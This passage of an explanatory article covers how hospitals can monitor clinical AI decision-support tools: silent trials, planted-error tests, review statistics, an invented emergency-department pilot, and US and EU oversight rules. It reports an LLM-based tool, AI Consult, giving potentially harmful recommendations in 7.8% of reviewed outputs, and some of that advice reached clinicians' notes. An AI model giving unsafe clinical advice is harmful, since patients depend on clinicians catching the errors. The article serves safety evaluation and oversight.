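| Silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the output | Accuracy and number of alerts on local patients | How clinicians respond | 227,091 encounters (first Epic version) |
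| Blinded review of records or outputs | Errors that experts can recognise | Facts missing from the record | 5,666 visits (AI Consult) |
| Planted-error test | Share of known errors that clinicians catch | Behaviour outside the test | 44 physicians with six cases each (ChatGPT in Pakistan) |
| Review of overrides | Whether clinicians were right to follow or reject advice | Patients for whom the tool gave no advice | 1,000 red-alert outputs (AI Consult) |
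| Incident reports | Harm that staff notice and report | Harm that nobody connects with the tool | 12 reports in nearly 40,000 visits (AI Consult) |
| Patient outcomes | Overall benefit or harm | Rare harms, and often their cause | 9,691 patients (AI Consult) |
| Work without the tool | Loss of skill | Errors clinicians make with the tool | 1,443 colonoscopies |

A silent trial is the natural first step because wrong output can't mislead anyone. But such a trial can't reveal display faults, such as the one that may have kept alerts from reaching the officer treating the infant at Penda.

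Planting errors in an AI's advice is the most direct test of whether clinicians catch its mistakes, but no hospital should do this in the care of real patients. A hospital can instead use invented patients' records in a training copy of its software, mixing the errors with correct advice so that clinicians can't pass by rejecting everything. Clinicians who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so they probably catch more errors in the test than they would in routine care.

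Overrides are easy to count because the software can log them, but the count means little without a review like the one the Kenyan physicians did, covering a sample of both accepted and rejected advice.

Incident reports are weakest at capturing cases where the tool should have raised an alert but didn't, as with Dr Rao's second patient. Karraz and Shahin point out that asking clinicians to commit to a view before they see the advice can't help in these cases, since there is no advice to prompt the question. A hospital could instead list all patients who developed sepsis each month, whether or not anyone filed a report, and check how many the tool had flagged in time.

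Any of these results can go out of date because of drift, a change in a tool's performance as patients, record-keeping or the software itself changes. To detect drift, a hospital has to repeat the same check regularly and whenever the vendor updates the model. Small monthly samples give false alarms. If a tool's true error rate stays at 2% and reviewers check 100 outputs a month, they will still find five or more errors in about one month in 20. Over a year, there is almost an even chance of at least one such false alarm.

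### How many clean reviews are enough

Suppose reviewers check n outputs and find no serious errors. The true rate is probably not zero, but there is a limit to how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 reviews with no serious errors, a hospital can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. It needs 3,000 such reviews to support a rate below 0.1%. If there is one serious error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of reviews, or 1.6% for 300 reviews.

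The rule assumes that the outputs are a random sample and that reviewers recognise every serious error. The first version of AI Consult shows how much the result depends on the reviewers. Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases in 2024 and found no harmful outputs in the 99 that had enough information to judge. The rule therefore gives an upper bound of 3% for the rate of harmful outputs.

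Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, then had a panel of physicians review 1,469 outputs from the same version. The panel judged that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, including 37 (2.5% of all outputs) with major safety concerns. If the rate had also been 7.8% by Penda's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups must have judged different outputs or, more likely, applied different standards. If Penda's team had counted only major concerns, at a rate of 2.5%, the chance of finding none would have been about 8%.

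The panel also reviewed what clinicians did next, which a hospital could not learn from the tool's outputs alone. Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up found that no patient had come to harm. In 118 cases, the tool's advice helped clinicians reduce a risk in their own notes.

The rule is unreliable for incident reports. Penda received no report of harm from AI Consult's advice in more than 20,000 visits with the tool, so the rule would give a maximum rate of about 0.015% (3 divided by 20,000). But nobody had reviewed all those visits for harm, so the true rate could be much higher.

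The later trial is better suited to the rule because researchers tried to follow up every patient. No serious adverse event among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group was judged to be due to the tool, so the upper bound on the rate of such events is about 0.06%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with up to about 250 such events a year.

### A tool that passes on satisfaction and fails on safety

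Suppose a hospital tests an AI assistant that suggests drug treatments in its emergency department. Sixty clinicians use it for eight weeks and receive 5,000 suggestions. Before the pilot, the hospital sets a minimum for each measure. It also decides that every safety measure must pass, whatever the satisfaction score. These are the invented results:

| Measure | Requirement | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
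| Clinicians satisfied with the tool | At least 75% | 51 of 60 (85%) | Passes |
| Serious errors in 1,000 randomly chosen suggestions | 95% upper bound below 1% | 3 errors, upper bound 0.8% | Passes |
| Correct suggestions accepted in a test with invented patients | At least 85% | 221 of 240 (92%) | Passes |
| Planted serious errors caught in the same test | At least 80% | 66 of 120 (55%) | Fails |
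| Serious harm reported as due to the tool | None | None | Passes |

The hospital should stop showing the tool's suggestions in this department and should not extend the tool to others. The 95% confidence interval for the share of planted errors caught runs from about 46% to 64%, so chance does not explain the failure.

Clinicians could be missing serious errors even if the tool rarely errs and the pilot recorded no harm. At an error rate of 0.3%, the 5,000 suggestions would have contained about 15 serious errors, of which clinicians would have missed about seven. Many such errors do no lasting damage, so a pilot of this size could easily pass without a report of harm. With 100,000 suggestions a year, clinicians would miss about 135 serious errors, or 60 if they caught 80% of them.

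The hospital could keep the tool running but hide its suggestions from clinicians while the vendor changes the display, for example to show the patient's weight and kidney function beside each suggested dose. The hospital would then repeat the test with new planted errors. If clinicians catch at least 80% of these errors and still accept the correct suggestions, the pilot can resume.

A pilot also needs a stop rule, so that staff don't have to wait eight weeks to switch off a dangerous tool. This hospital could have its reviewers check 250 suggestions every two weeks and stop showing the tool's advice the same day if either of these things happens:

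- The reviewers find six or more serious errors in a batch of 250.
- An investigation finds that wrong advice probably contributed to a death or serious injury.

If the true error rate were 1%, a batch would contain six or more serious errors only about 4% of the time, so finding six is a good reason to suspect a higher rate. The hospital should give the decision to someone who is not responsible for the tool's success, such as the head of patient safety.

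### What guidance and law ask for

The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), last updated in February 2026, lists questions for physicians about a tool's purpose, the data behind it, its risks, its performance, and how it fits into clinical work. The questions also cover how the hospital will detect adverse events and drift, who is responsible for monitoring, and how the vendor will handle updates. The association deliberately leaves the acceptable level of risk to each practice, so a hospital could answer every question without deciding how many planted errors its clinicians must catch.

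The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published joint guidance in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, train staff, monitor tools after adoption and report safety events confidentially. This guidance is voluntary too. It would support the regular reviews in the example, but the hospital would have to choose the sample sizes and the stop rule.

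In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software it regulates as a medical device. A law passed in December 2016 exempts some of this software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

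The exemption depends on whether clinicians can check the advice, but the example shows that they may still fail to do so. Even when a tool is regulated as a device, the FDA does not always require clinical testing before clearing it, according to the American Medical Association. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

FDA guidance is not binding, but device law already imposes some binding duties. For example, US hospitals must report a death to the FDA within 10 working days of learning that a medical device may have caused or contributed to it.

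Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the planted-error test. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. For high-risk AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

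Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. The emergency department in the example could have a trained clinician in charge of every decision and a working off switch, and its clinicians would still miss 45% of the planted errors.
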